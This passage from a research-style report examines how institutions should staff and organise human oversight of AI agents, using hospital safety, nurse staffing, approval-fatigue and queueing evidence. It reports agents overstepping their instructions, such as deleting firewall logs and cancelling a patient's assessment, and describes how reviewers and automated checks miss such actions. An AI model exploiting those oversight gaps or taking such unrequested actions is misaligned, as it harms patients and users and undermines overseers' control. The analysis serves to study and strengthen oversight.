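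Leveson and colleagues also doubted that the original cases were as hard as they looked. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers built in slack. Rochlin and colleagues similarly observe, in a note to the carrier article, that controllers stay well away from the limit by following fixed rules such as five-mile spacing between aircraft. This is control rather than oversight, and it supports the design explanation. It also suggests that design and oversight work together, since controllers can catch errors only because the spacing gives them time.

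A more basic problem is that researchers chose organisations they already believed to be reliable. Roberts accepts that most work in the field still does this, which is called selecting on the dependent variable. Even if nine in ten safe plants trained their staff constantly, this would be evidence that training helps only if a smaller share of unsafe plants did so, but the Berkeley group had no unsafe plants to compare.

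Not long before the carrier article appeared, the Enterprise ran aground on a rock off San Diego, possibly in part because it was in a difficult exercise that combined two normally separate ones. Its navigation bridge worked under more formal rules than its flight deck, and Roberts thought that the flight deck's rule about halting operations would help on the bridge too. The flight deck team was very reliable, although both teams served on the same ship and under the same Navy discipline. This was a single accident with several possible causes, but it suggests that reliability depends more on the team and the task than on the institution.

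Pacific Gas & Electric's nuclear plant was one of the model cases, but Roberts lists the explosion of the company's gas pipeline at San Bruno, California, among later failures of reliability. The group had studied parts of larger organisations, and Roberts warns that the parts may not represent the whole. A utility could oversee an AI agent well in its control room and still have nobody overseeing another in its records department.

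Even the organisations held up as models of high reliability may not match the theory today. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between theory and practice in air traffic control. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* (2018) argues that researchers have oversimplified the processes that undermine their recommendations.

### What hospitals found when they tried it

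Most of the quantitative evidence comes from hospitals. In 2007 Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe published the Safety Organizing Scale, nine statements about how colleagues on a ward behave, such as whether they discuss mistakes and what to learn from them. Nurses rate each statement from 1 to 7. The original study surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 units at 13 US hospitals, and units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and falls over the following six months. *High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles and Patient Safety* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) cites a later study of nursing units in which each extra point was associated with 25% fewer medication errors and 37% fewer patient falls.

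These differences are large, and the original study measured behaviour before it counted incidents, unlike much of the research on readiness scores. A ward can lower its error count by not reporting errors, but this bias probably makes the measured difference smaller than the true one, because careful wards are likely to report a larger share of their errors. Amy Edmondson found, in work cited by the 1999 paper, that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them. Falls are also harder to hide than wrong doses, and the difference for falls was larger.

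Other explanations are possible. A ward with enough staff may have time both to discuss mistakes and to avoid them, and a ward may rate itself as careful because it has had few accidents. A survey cannot rule out either explanation, even with a large sample.

Results for whole hospitals are less consistent. Vogus and colleagues describe a survey of how far 46 institutions in a US children's hospital network had adopted high-reliability practices. About 80% rated themselves as "approaching high reliability" and none as beginners. When researchers compared such ratings with an index of serious harm, only a higher rating for safety culture was associated with less harm; the ratings for leadership and process improvement were not, and neither was the overall score. As with the readiness questionnaire, a high rating shared by most hospitals is little help in identifying the safer ones.

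The US veterans' health system has put a lot of effort into applying these ideas. Researchers tried the same maturity ratings at six of its hospitals and found that the ratings differed between hospitals, but the researchers could not yet say how a hospital should use its rating to improve. In 38 programmes across the system, staff using a tool based on these ideas stopped more than 128,000 potentially inappropriate medicines, which saved over $4 million. This is impressive, but the 128,000 figure counts decisions rather than patients kept from harm, and a good medicines checklist that wasn't based on these ideas might have done as well.

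A rapid evidence review for the Department of Veterans Affairs by Veazie, Peterson and Bourne (2019) found that programmes with several components that ran for at least two years were associated with better safety culture and fewer serious safety events. The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low because each programme had been studied only once. PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a primer last reviewed in 2024, likewise notes that few studies report any effect on patient safety.

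Most of the favourable reports compare a hospital with its own past. The University of Mississippi Medical Center, for example, reported improvements of roughly 10% to 60% on different safety measures. A hospital tends to start a safety programme after a bad year, and the next year is usually better even without a programme. Hospitals also improve for unrelated reasons, and those whose programmes fail rarely write them up.

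A study at a Canadian children's hospital may explain some of the disappointing results. Staff could point to measures that matched the first three principles, but resilience and deference to expertise had spread much less. The measures often targeted nurses, and the hospital applied the principles only piecemeal because of existing hierarchies. Training nurses to notice problems without changing how doctors and managers work improves the first step of oversight but doesn't address who has the authority to act.

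Researchers could test these programmes better by assigning wards or hospitals to them at random, or by having all of them join in a random order and comparing early starters with those still waiting. Where neither is possible, they could track incidents for years before and after the start and compare the trend with similar hospitals without the programme. All three designs need many sites, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose each hospital has four serious events a year and the programme halves them. Even if the hospitals are otherwise identical, a trial needs about 12 hospital-years per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each hospital has only one event in ten years, the trial needs more than 450 hospital-years per group.

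A cheaper way to study oversight of AI agents is to plant harmless errors in an agent's work, randomly assign teams to different rotas or different rules about who may stop the agent, and count how many errors each team stops in time. This shows directly whether the rotas or rules affect how many errors teams stop, and it does not depend on staff reporting their own failures. However, staff who know about the drills may watch more closely than usual.

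### When one member of the team is an agent

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied this research to AI before today's agents existed. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), he argues that in high-risk work the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation, as the US Navy tried to do with the crews of its Aegis air-defence ships. It follows that institutions should not deploy AI where the people around it could never reach that standard.

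Dietterich's example is face recognition. In 15 trials at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of the alarms were wrong. He thinks a police force could manage this by having staff check every alarm and look for patterns. An officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, would not have time to check, even if the software were identical.

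The standard is hard to apply in advance, though. An organisation is called "high-reliability" after a long record of safe operation, and a hospital installing its first agent has no such record. It can only check whether the conditions for high reliability are in place, and researchers have not settled which conditions matter. Dietterich also wants the AI to monitor its human colleagues for complacency or overconfidence and to halt operations when it finds them. In a hospital this could cause harm, since halting treatment is not always safe.

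Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, propose building the five principles into the agents themselves. In a group of coding agents, they would implement commitment to resilience as a separate agent that finds and fixes bugs, deference to expertise as permission for a subordinate agent to refuse an unsafe order, and preoccupation with failure as a training reward that goes mainly to code that runs successfully from start to finish. That reward loses most of the idea of preoccupation with failure, because an agent rewarded for success has no reason to report a failure similar to the praise that the sailor with the lost tool received.

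Xian and colleagues have not tested the scheme. They suggest testing whether a principle raises average performance over a set of tasks compared with a baseline, but this would miss the rare, serious errors that matter most in a hospital. An agent could get 97% of bookings right instead of 95% and still delete a cancer patient's referral once a year. Xian and colleagues do accept that agents are poor copies of people and that a group of agents cannot simply adopt a human organisation's structure.

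Several things that make the flight deck work would change if a crew member were an agent. The listeners on a carrier catch a wrong setting because they know the routine by heart and hear when something does not fit. An agent chooses its own sequence of steps, so its overseers may have no routine to compare it with. An institution can restore some of this check by making the agent announce its plan in a fixed format or by limiting it to a few standard sequences, but either measure gives up part of the flexibility the institution paid for.

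Backup also works differently with AI agents. Two people who each miss 10% of errors will together miss about 1%, provided their misses are unrelated. Two copies of the same model may well miss the same errors, and then the second adds almost nothing. Dietterich recommends combining different models for this reason, and a person who knows the work differs from a model even more than another model does.

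Sailors on the flight deck stay alert partly because they all have something to do. People overseeing a good agent may have very little to do, which would recreate Bainbridge's problem of the idle monitor. De Rooij's (2025) thesis on automating air traffic control opens with a warning from the psychologist Peter Hancock that people who seldom have to respond will rarely do so when they are needed.

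A supplier can update an agent by replacing its model overnight, in every clinic at once, and what staff have learned about its behaviour may no longer hold. The Navy replaces a carrier's crew gradually, and experienced chief petty officers bring knowledge with them when they move between similar ships. After a refit, the crew starts by handling single aircraft and spends weeks building up to a full deck. An updated agent could start in the same way, with one clinic and a clerk checking every change.

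## How many overseers do AI agents need, and what must they be able to do?

One clerk can probably check every booking change a newly updated agent makes in one clinic. When the agent works in ten clinics, the hospital has to work out how many clerks to put on duty and whether they still know enough about booking to spot a bad change. The workload claim is that oversight fails more often where items needing judgement arrive faster than the overseers on duty can examine them. The practice claim is that it also fails more often where overseers cannot do the task themselves or no longer practise it.

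### The arithmetic of review

Take three overseers with six usable hours each, after breaks, handovers and phone calls. If it takes four minutes to examine an item properly, they can examine

3 × 6 × 60 ÷ 4 = 270 items a day.

If 400 items arrive each day, overseers who review them all have 1,080 ÷ 400 = 2.7 minutes for each. If they spend four minutes on each item instead, they leave 130 unexamined a day, and the backlog reaches 650 after five days. Reviewing all 400 at four minutes each would take 1,600 minutes a day, so the hospital would need a fourth overseer and a little under half of a fifth overseer's day.

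The workload claim follows from this arithmetic if reviewers catch fewer problems when they are rushed or late, which is plausible. But the claim also depends on each item needing four minutes of review. If two minutes is enough, a team with 2.7 minutes per item is not overloaded.

Having enough capacity on average is also not enough. Three overseers can examine 45 items an hour. If 60 arrive between nine and ten o'clock and 30 in the next hour, the average is exactly 45, but at ten there are 15 items waiting and nobody will reach the last of them for almost 20 minutes. Waits grow steeply as overseers get busier. For a single overseer who averages four minutes an item, with items arriving at random and review times varying widely, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of

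4 × load ÷ (1 − load) minutes,

where load is the fraction of time the overseer is busy. At 80% the wait is 16 minutes, and at 95% it is 76 minutes. A manager who wants no idle overseers is therefore asking for long queues.

The robotics paper *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements of one robot at a time to estimate that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. It cautions that these averages put no limit on how many robots need help at once or how long they wait. It proposes pausing only the robot that needs help while the others carry on. This works for any agent that can wait safely, and institutions should probably find out which of their agents can do so before hiring overseers.

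### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed the measure. As *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains, it depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. Then

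fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If an agent can run alone for 12 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 3 minutes of attention (its interaction time), one overseer can handle 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5 agents. While one agent runs alone, the overseer can attend to the other four. The overseer then works all 15 minutes of every cycle, and the calculation works only if no two agents need attention at once.

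Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell adjusted the formula to account for waiting. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a set of teaching slides on their work (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), lists three kinds of wait. A vehicle waits while the operator understands and solves its problem, is busy with other vehicles, or has yet to respond to a new situation. A simple way to allow for waiting is to add it to the interaction time. If each of the five agents waits one minute in the queue and two more before the overseer grasps what has changed, the calculation becomes 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 3 agents.

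That reduction is consistent with the drone simulations in Cummings and Mitchell's *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2008). Accounting for waiting time cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. Even with highly automated drones, where the operator only handled exceptions, it cut the number by 36%.

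Fan-out is a poor measure for some AI agents because it assumes that performance declines gradually when nobody is watching, which leaves a safe interval. An agent might rebook patients correctly for six hours and then delete a waiting list in a second. The neglect time for such an action is close to zero, so the formula gives a fan-out of one, meaning that one person must watch each agent constantly. A hospital that cannot afford this has to make the agent stop and ask for approval before such actions, which adds its requests to the queue of items to review.

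### Attention runs out before the shift does

These calculations assume that overseers are as attentive in the last hour of a shift as in the first. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour.

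In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system. They concluded that it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. People who use AI agents usually have a competing task because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, they are trying to get their own work done with the agent while judging the safety of each step.

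*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approval fatigue. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment, where the agent asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

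Anthropic published this to justify replacing approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% may have happened because people who click quickly get through more requests. But even the fresh testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, and Anthropic's account mentions no backlog or time limit. So a team can have enough scheduled hours and still miss most dangerous commands.

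A smaller study had better results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people with no software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions, spending about eight seconds on each decision. They had some advantages over Anthropic's testers: plain descriptions, a short session, and many bad actions to find. A hospital can also use plain descriptions, but its overseers will see bad actions much less often, because a useful agent will rarely do anything harmful. Some of the seven actions were fairly innocent, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group approved. However, 35% let the assistant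 permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Outside experiments, people often stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, which spares them hundreds of requests a session. In 31 the request showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. Such reports leave out the occasions when review worked, so they are weak evidence of how often it fails. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Skipping review under time pressure fits the workload claim, but familiarity would be a problem even in a well-staffed team.

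People can approve fewer of an agent's actions and still oversee it closely. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic's usage data show that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving to monitoring, though the figures don't show whether they interrupt the right steps. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but users do seem to read the plans. An institution might make better use of its overseers' judgement by asking them fewer, larger questions, provided that something else checks the details.

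### What nurse staffing can and cannot show

Hospitals have better evidence that the number of people each worker watches affects safety. In 2014, Linda Aiken and colleagues published a large European study of nurse staffing and deaths among surgical patients. Sermeus (2016), in *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference*, summarises its main result as a 7% higher likelihood of a patient dying within 30 days of admission for each additional patient per nurse. *The impact of nurse staffing levels and nurse's education on patient mortality*, a Belgian study, puts the overall death rate in Aiken's data at 1.2%, so one more patient per nurse corresponds to roughly 8 extra deaths per 10,000 patients. One nurse in four also said they lacked the time to monitor patients properly, which is the part of nursing closest to overseeing an agent.

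Aiken's study was observational, and hospitals with more nurses may also have more doctors or better equipment. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, warn that studies of a single staff group might overestimate its effect. The Belgian study had a stronger design because it followed wards over time, and its results were in the same direction as Aiken's.

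The general lesson applies to AI agents, but the nurse-to-patient ratio can't be carried over directly. Nurses treat patients as well as watching them, so some of the deaths may result from care that nobody had time to give. Many patients deteriorate over hours, which gives a nurse several chances to notice, while an agent can do its damage between checks. Patients also mostly deteriorate independently of one another, whereas a software update can make twenty copies of an agent go wrong on the same morning, leaving far too few overseers even if there were enough the day before.

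The workload claim would be doubtful if teams that receive more items than they can examine stopped as large a share of planted errors as similar teams with time to spare. A hospital could test this by varying the number of overseers on randomly chosen days while keeping the agent's work the same. The claim would also matter less if most oversight failures happened on quiet shifts, when boredom is a more likely cause than overload.

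### Do overseers lose the skill they need?

Bainbridge argued that skills fade when operators stop using them. The best-known evidence on AI comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others.

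The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations without it afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. When the doctors used the AI, the rate was 25.3%, still lower than their rate before it was introduced.

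The AI may have made the doctors worse, but if they were hurrying to see more patients, the result supports the workload claim instead. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Over a similar period, the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The time each doctor spent withdrawing the camera might have shown whether they hurried, but the researchers did not have it. The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, though they could not rule out other differences between the two groups of patients. The largest falls came at the centres with the highest starting rates, which would also happen if those rates had been partly luck.

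After the AI arrived, the doctors still performed 47% of their examinations without it, so they had hardly stopped practising. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be closer to complacency than to a lost skill, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word too, and more manual practice might not fix the problem.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant changes. For the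 seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for the mix of patients, the last rate was about the same as the first. Trainees normally improve over two years, which could hide some loss of skill, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. The effect may therefore be real but temporary. This is limited comfort for an institution with AI agents, because its overseers will keep working with the agent every day. It does suggest that skills lost for a few months can be regained. Neither study shows what happens to the skills of a clerk who books no clinics by hand for three years.

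The other half of the practice claim, about overseers who could never do the task well, has firmer support. In the mammogram experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled inexperienced readers much more often than very experienced ones. In Aiken's study, every 10% increase in nurses with bachelor's degrees was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of patient death. A degree is a crude measure of skill, and better hospitals may attract more graduates, but Sermeus links the result to the knowledge nurses need to detect risks early.

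To refute the claim that overseers need regular practice, researchers would have to show that people who cannot do a task, or have not done it for a year, catch as many planted errors as people who do it every week, when both have the same time per item. An institution could randomly assign half of its overseers a regular day of manual work and compare how many planted errors each group catches after six months. If the groups did equally well, it could stop paying for the practice days.

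### Letting AI look first

If people cannot read 400 items, an AI model could read them first and pass only the doubtful ones to people. There is a good case for this, because the automated check in Anthropic's experiment blocked 89.0% of the same dangerous commands and did no worse in long sessions. The testers caught only six commands that it missed, and counting those as well would have raised the total to 89.6%.

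The check can still miss dangerous actions, though. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The check missed 17% of these cases, but wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. Someone who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not agreed to overwrite its history. A hospital agent could make the same kind of mistake with a doctor's note that says "clear Thursday".

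AI review also helps less if people approve flagged actions that they should block. In another group in Yan's study, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions, let eight run and sent ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven and approved the rest. The group without AI review blocked slightly more, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants with AI review also spent longer on each decision, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but the extra time did not visibly help.

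A third group, which set standing rules, did worse, blocking about 20 percentage points less than the people who decided on each action one by one. For actions such as spending money or deleting files, this group chose in advance whether the assistant was always allowed, never allowed or had to ask first. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about.

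Staff time falls by less than the number of items they review, because the AI takes the easy ones. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls. Its staff were left with only difficult calls and became more stressed. In the review example, the 400 items might be 300 easy ones at two minutes each and 100 hard ones at ten, which keeps the average at four. If AI handles all the easy ones, the number of items falls by 75%, but the work falls by only 37.5%, from 1,600 minutes to 1,000.

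Someone also has to check the items the AI passed, or the institution will never learn what the AI misses. Reading 30 of the 300 passed items each day would take another hour, bringing the total to 1,060 minutes. Three overseers have 1,080 minutes between them, so they would be busy 98% of the time, which would likely cause long queues. Four would be busy 74% of the time. If the AI passes one harmful item a day, a sample of 30 has a one-in-ten chance of including it, so the overseers would take about ten days on average to find the first.

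These overseers need more skill than the people they replace. Every item they see was either difficult for the AI or already classified by it as safe, so they need to know the work well enough to disagree. They should read the agent's raw actions rather than its summary, and check whether someone authorised to request the action had done so. David Bates of Harvard, speaking at the same workshop, worried that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate. Anthropic does not present its check as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, which seems to include a utility's valves or a hospital's drug orders.

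### What an institution can record

Most of the numbers needed to run an oversight team and test the two claims are easy to collect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend collecting several of them.

| Measure | How to record it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Items per overseer-hour | Divide arrivals by overseers on duty, hour by hour | More than 15, if an item needs four minutes |
| Time per item | Log when an overseer opens and closes each item | Time falls while approvals stay constant, or does not rise for complex items |
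| Disagreement | Count refusals, corrections and requests for more information | The rate falls through a shift |
| Planted errors stopped | Insert harmless known errors at random times | Detection falls late in a shift or on busy days |
| Manual practice | Count hours each overseer spends on the task without the agent | None for months |

Planted errors are the most useful measure, because every other row can look good while overseers miss things. A team that stops 16 out of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so a bad month may be due to chance. With 80 out of 100, the interval is about 71% to 87%. Managers should therefore pool results over several months before comparing shifts, and should plant errors that resemble the agent's real ones. Overseers who miss several can take a break, move to other work or retrain, as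 Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to any measure that becomes a target. If a manager judges overseers on minutes per item, some will leave items open without reviewing them.

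## Who must answer for an agent, and who may stop it?

A hospital can have enough skilled overseers on duty and still fail to stop an agent's harmful action. The nurse who spots the action may lack the authority to stop the agent, or may find that nobody in the hospital answers for it. The owner claim is that oversight fails more often where no named person in the institution answers for the agent, its access and its retirement. The authority claim is that oversight fails more often where the person watching the agent needs permission to stop it.

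An agent needs an owner to do the work that an overseer on a shift cannot. Somebody has to check the agent's access months after launch, act when several shifts report the same fault, and shut the agent down when the hospital no longer needs it. If this work belongs to everyone, each person can assume that a colleague is doing it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies, gives an invented example. An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing and checks its broad access only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent taking every action. An agent can also keep running after the person who installed it has left,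 as when a departed doctor's AI note-taker joined a meeting at an Ontario hospital.

The authority claim follows from what it costs an overseer to be wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *p* that the agent is doing harm. Pausing it prevents a loss *L* if she is right and wastes a cost *c* if she is wrong, so pausing is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or

*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *L*).

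If the harm an agent might do is 49 times as bad as a needless pause, the person overseeing it should pause it whenever she thinks the chance of harm is above 2%. But if she expects a reprimand for a false alarm, and dreads it as much as the harm, she will wait until she is more than 50% sure. Having to ask permission probably has a similar effect, because she must be sure enough to persuade someone else. The Navy's flight-deck rule removes both obstacles by letting sailors halt operations without asking and not punishing them for mistakes.

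Researchers could test whether named owners improve oversight in an institution with dozens of ownerless agents. They would give a random half of the agents a named owner who has time for the job and the power to change access. If the two groups had similar numbers of unneeded permissions and undetected harmful actions after a year, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that owners help. Comparing hospitals that have owners with hospitals that don't would give much weaker evidence, because a hospital careful enough to name owners is probably careful in other ways.

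A hospital could test the claim that overseers stop more errors in time when they don't need permission to stop the agent. It would plant errors, then let overseers stop the agent at once on some randomly chosen shifts and require them to ask a duty manager first on others. The claim would fail if overseers stopped the same share of errors in time on both kinds of shift. The hospital should also count needless pauses, because if they did more damage than the errors, letting overseers stop the agent at once would be a bad rule even if the claim were true.

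### Six roles in one discharge

Institutions often merge six roles. The user gives the agent a task. The overseer watches what it does and can stop it. The named owner answers for the agent as long as it exists, including what it may access and when to retire it. The technical maintainer keeps it running and changes its settings. The vendor supplies and updates the software. The executive accepts the remaining risk on the institution's behalf.

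The table shows one way to divide the rights over an invented agent that books hospital discharges.

| Role | Who | Start | Widen access | Pause | Retire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Ward nurse | Yes, for own patients | No | Yes | No |
| Overseer | Discharge coordinator on duty | No | No | Yes, without asking | May propose it |
| Named owner | Head of patient flow | Approves launch and every restart | Yes, within the risk already accepted | Yes | Yes |
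| Technical maintainer | Hospital IT engineer | No | Only on the owner's instruction | Yes | Closes the agent's accounts |
| Vendor | Software supplier | No | No | Yes, and tells the owner | No |
| Executive | Chief operating officer | No | Accepts or refuses new kinds of risk | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the hospital is short of beds on a Friday afternoon. A ward nurse asks the agent to arrange the discharge of an 84-year-old man who is well enough to leave. The agent orders his medicines, books a car and writes to his family doctor. It also cancels Monday's assessment of the care he needs at home, because waiting for it would delay his discharge. The discharge coordinator sees the cancellation and pauses the agent. Existing bookings stay in place, and staff restore the assessment and arrange the afternoon's other discharges by phone.

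The IT engineer then finds out why the agent was able to cancel an assessment. Somebody had given it permission to edit the community-care records during a pilot, and nobody had withdrawn that permission. The owner has the access removed and lets the agent restart. If she wanted it to book assessments as well, the chief operating officer would first have to accept the extra risk. When the hospital retires the agent, the owner has to decide who takes over its work and make sure the engineer closes every account it used.

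Everyone in the table can pause this agent, but only the owner can restart it. A needless pause leads to some phone calls, but restarting too early may repeat the harm. The coordinator is also under pressure to clear the queue and may not know what caused the fault.

The right to start a task needs a limit too. In another invented case from the Australian Signals Directorate, someone outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this, even though the user's do not. A ward nurse should be able to ask the discharge agent only for things she is allowed to do herself.

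A small clinic won't have six people to spare, so it will have to combine roles, and some combine better than others. A nurse who needs a bed is a poor choice as the only overseer of the discharge that will free it, because that need may sway the decision. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending that gives this worry some support. Employees overseeing AI recommendations tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An IT engineer is a doubtful owner because he can see every permission but cannot judge whether an 84-year-old is safe at home. The owner claim requires somebody inside the institution, so a vendor's account manager cannot be the owner.

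### Do clear roles improve performance?

QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a research summary for child welfare employers, distinguishes role ambiguity, where people have too little information about their job, from role conflict, where they have too much contradictory information. A coordinator who doesn't know whether she may pause the agent faces role ambiguity. If one manager tells her to pause it when in doubt and another tells her to keep beds moving, she faces role conflict.

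Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) revisited*, pooled 74 samples of workers and found that job performance had a modest correlation of −0.21 with role ambiguity and only −0.07 with role conflict. If role ambiguity and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.21 means that about 57% of people with clearer-than-average roles would perform better than average, against 50% if there were no connection. An earlier and smaller meta-analysis by Abramis (1994), *Work Role Ambiguity, Job Satisfaction, and Job Performance*, found a very weak link between role ambiguity and performance that varied between studies. These are correlations, so part of the link may exist because good workers get clearer instructions or find out for themselves what their job is. The studies also measured general job performance, which is very different from stopping a harmful action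 in time.

Research on hospital handovers measures something closer to oversight. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied I-PASS, a fixed format for handing over patients between shifts of junior doctors. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists actions and who is responsible for each, and explains what to do if things go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. In nine children's hospitals with 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from care fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable injuries hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8), which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply healthier.

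The study compared errors at each hospital before and after the programme, and they fell significantly at only six of the nine. The programme also included workshops, simulation and observation by senior doctors, so nobody knows how much the list of responsible people contributed. Still, handovers took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient. Adding a line about who is watching the agent tonight and what it is currently doing would take very little extra time.

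Crew resource management is more relevant to the question of authority. Airlines developed this training after crashes in which junior crew members had noticed a problem but did not challenge the captain forcefully enough. The US veterans' health system adapted it for operating theatres, teaching staff to challenge one another over safety risks and to hold checklist-guided briefings. Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, examined 182,409 operations at 108 hospitals. Annual deaths fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had trained their staff and by 7% at the 34 that had not yet.

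The researchers did not assign hospitals to the training at random, and the trained group started with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations against 15. Both groups finished at 14, so some of the trained group's larger fall may have been a return to normal after bad years. When the researchers matched similar hospitals, the decline was still about 50% greater with training. This is fairly good evidence that it helps when junior staff speak up. However, speaking up is weaker than a right to stop the operation, because the surgeon can still overrule them.

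A formal right to overrule a system may be hard to use in practice. TechDispatch describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that got different levels of help. Advisers had the formal right to override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, so the case does not separate the effects of workload from those of limited authority.

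### Blame without control

Giving someone a role can also make oversight worse if the role brings blame without power. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed or managed it.

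Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. A different valve, left closed after a test two days earlier, blocked the backup supply, and no indicator in the control room showed that valve's position. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They relied on a tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

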